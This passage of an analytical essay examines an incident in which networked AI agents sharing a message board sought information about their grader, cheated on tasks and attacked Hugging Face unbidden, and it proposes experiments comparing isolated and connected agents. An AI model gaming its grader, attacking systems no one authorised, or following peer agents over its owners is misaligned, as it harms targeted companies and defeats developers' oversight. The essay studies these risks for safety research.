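METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about the grader, which would help with their own tasks, and only 21 as mentioning helping others. The classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR's staff did not have time to check its labels closely. The group also restrained its members at least once, when an agent asked whether it should email a real researcher for access to data and another vetoed the idea.

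Much of the difference probably came from sharing discoveries. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a company. If they work in isolation, an average of 1.2 get in. If they share what they find, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one finds a way in, and then all the others can use it. The average number that can get in rises to about 840, though no agent has become more skilled or more willing to do harm.

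These agents were not safe to begin with, since many would have cheated alone, which their owner did not intend. The incident therefore does not refute the inference, but it does undermine the hope that a small fault in each agent adds up to only a small fault in the whole. It also shows how easily a test can miss the fault. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other, so a developer who tested the same agents only on solvable tasks would have seen much less of this behaviour.

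### How experts ranked the risk

Before the attack, experts did not put groups of agents near the top of their worries. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 by the Delphi method, in which people give ratings and reasons, see one another's answers and can then change their own. Over three rounds the experts rated 24 risks for the following five years. Multi-agent risks were not among the five they considered most severe if governments and companies took no new precautions:

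| Risk | Average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, even with practical, affordable precautions. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe in the survey, a fairly low threshold given that the world economy produces that much in a little over eight hours. The percentages are therefore not estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe in the sense used here.

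The ranking is also a poor guide to how much connections between agents matter, because the categories overlap. The attack on Hugging Face, which no person ordered, would fit the survey's definition of dangerous capabilities at least as well as it would fit a category about groups. If connections mainly make other risks worse, much of the harm they cause will be counted under those risks.

### Testing the same agents alone and connected

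The two readings of the Hugging Face incident predict different results if somebody runs the same agents, with the same tasks and time limits, under three conditions in a properly sealed environment that contains a decoy company:

1. Each agent works alone.
2. The agents share a message board.
3. Each agent works alone but sees a board of prepared messages, which encourage it to attack the decoy but contain no useful discoveries.

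Researchers would measure the same harm in each condition, such as how many agents attack the decoy and how much data they take. They would have to compare the connected group with all the isolated agents combined, since 1,200 separate attempts are more dangerous than one even without a message board. If the totals were similar, the danger would come from the agents themselves. If the connected agents did much more harm, a rise in the third condition would suggest that agents follow their peers, while a rise only in the second would suggest that shared knowledge matters more.

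To test whether making each machine safe makes the network safe, researchers would need agents that do no harm alone, which is hard to establish. If 1,200 isolated runs produce no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400. They would need many more runs before they could attribute a few harmful acts by connected agents to the connections.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test with the original research model, which the company has made inaccessible even to its own researchers. OpenAI plans to do more training and testing with interacting agents, partly to make them resist messages from unverified sources. Researchers would still learn little about a mixture of agents from many developers by testing copies of one company's model, so they would have to repeat the comparison with mixed groups, and again when the models changed.
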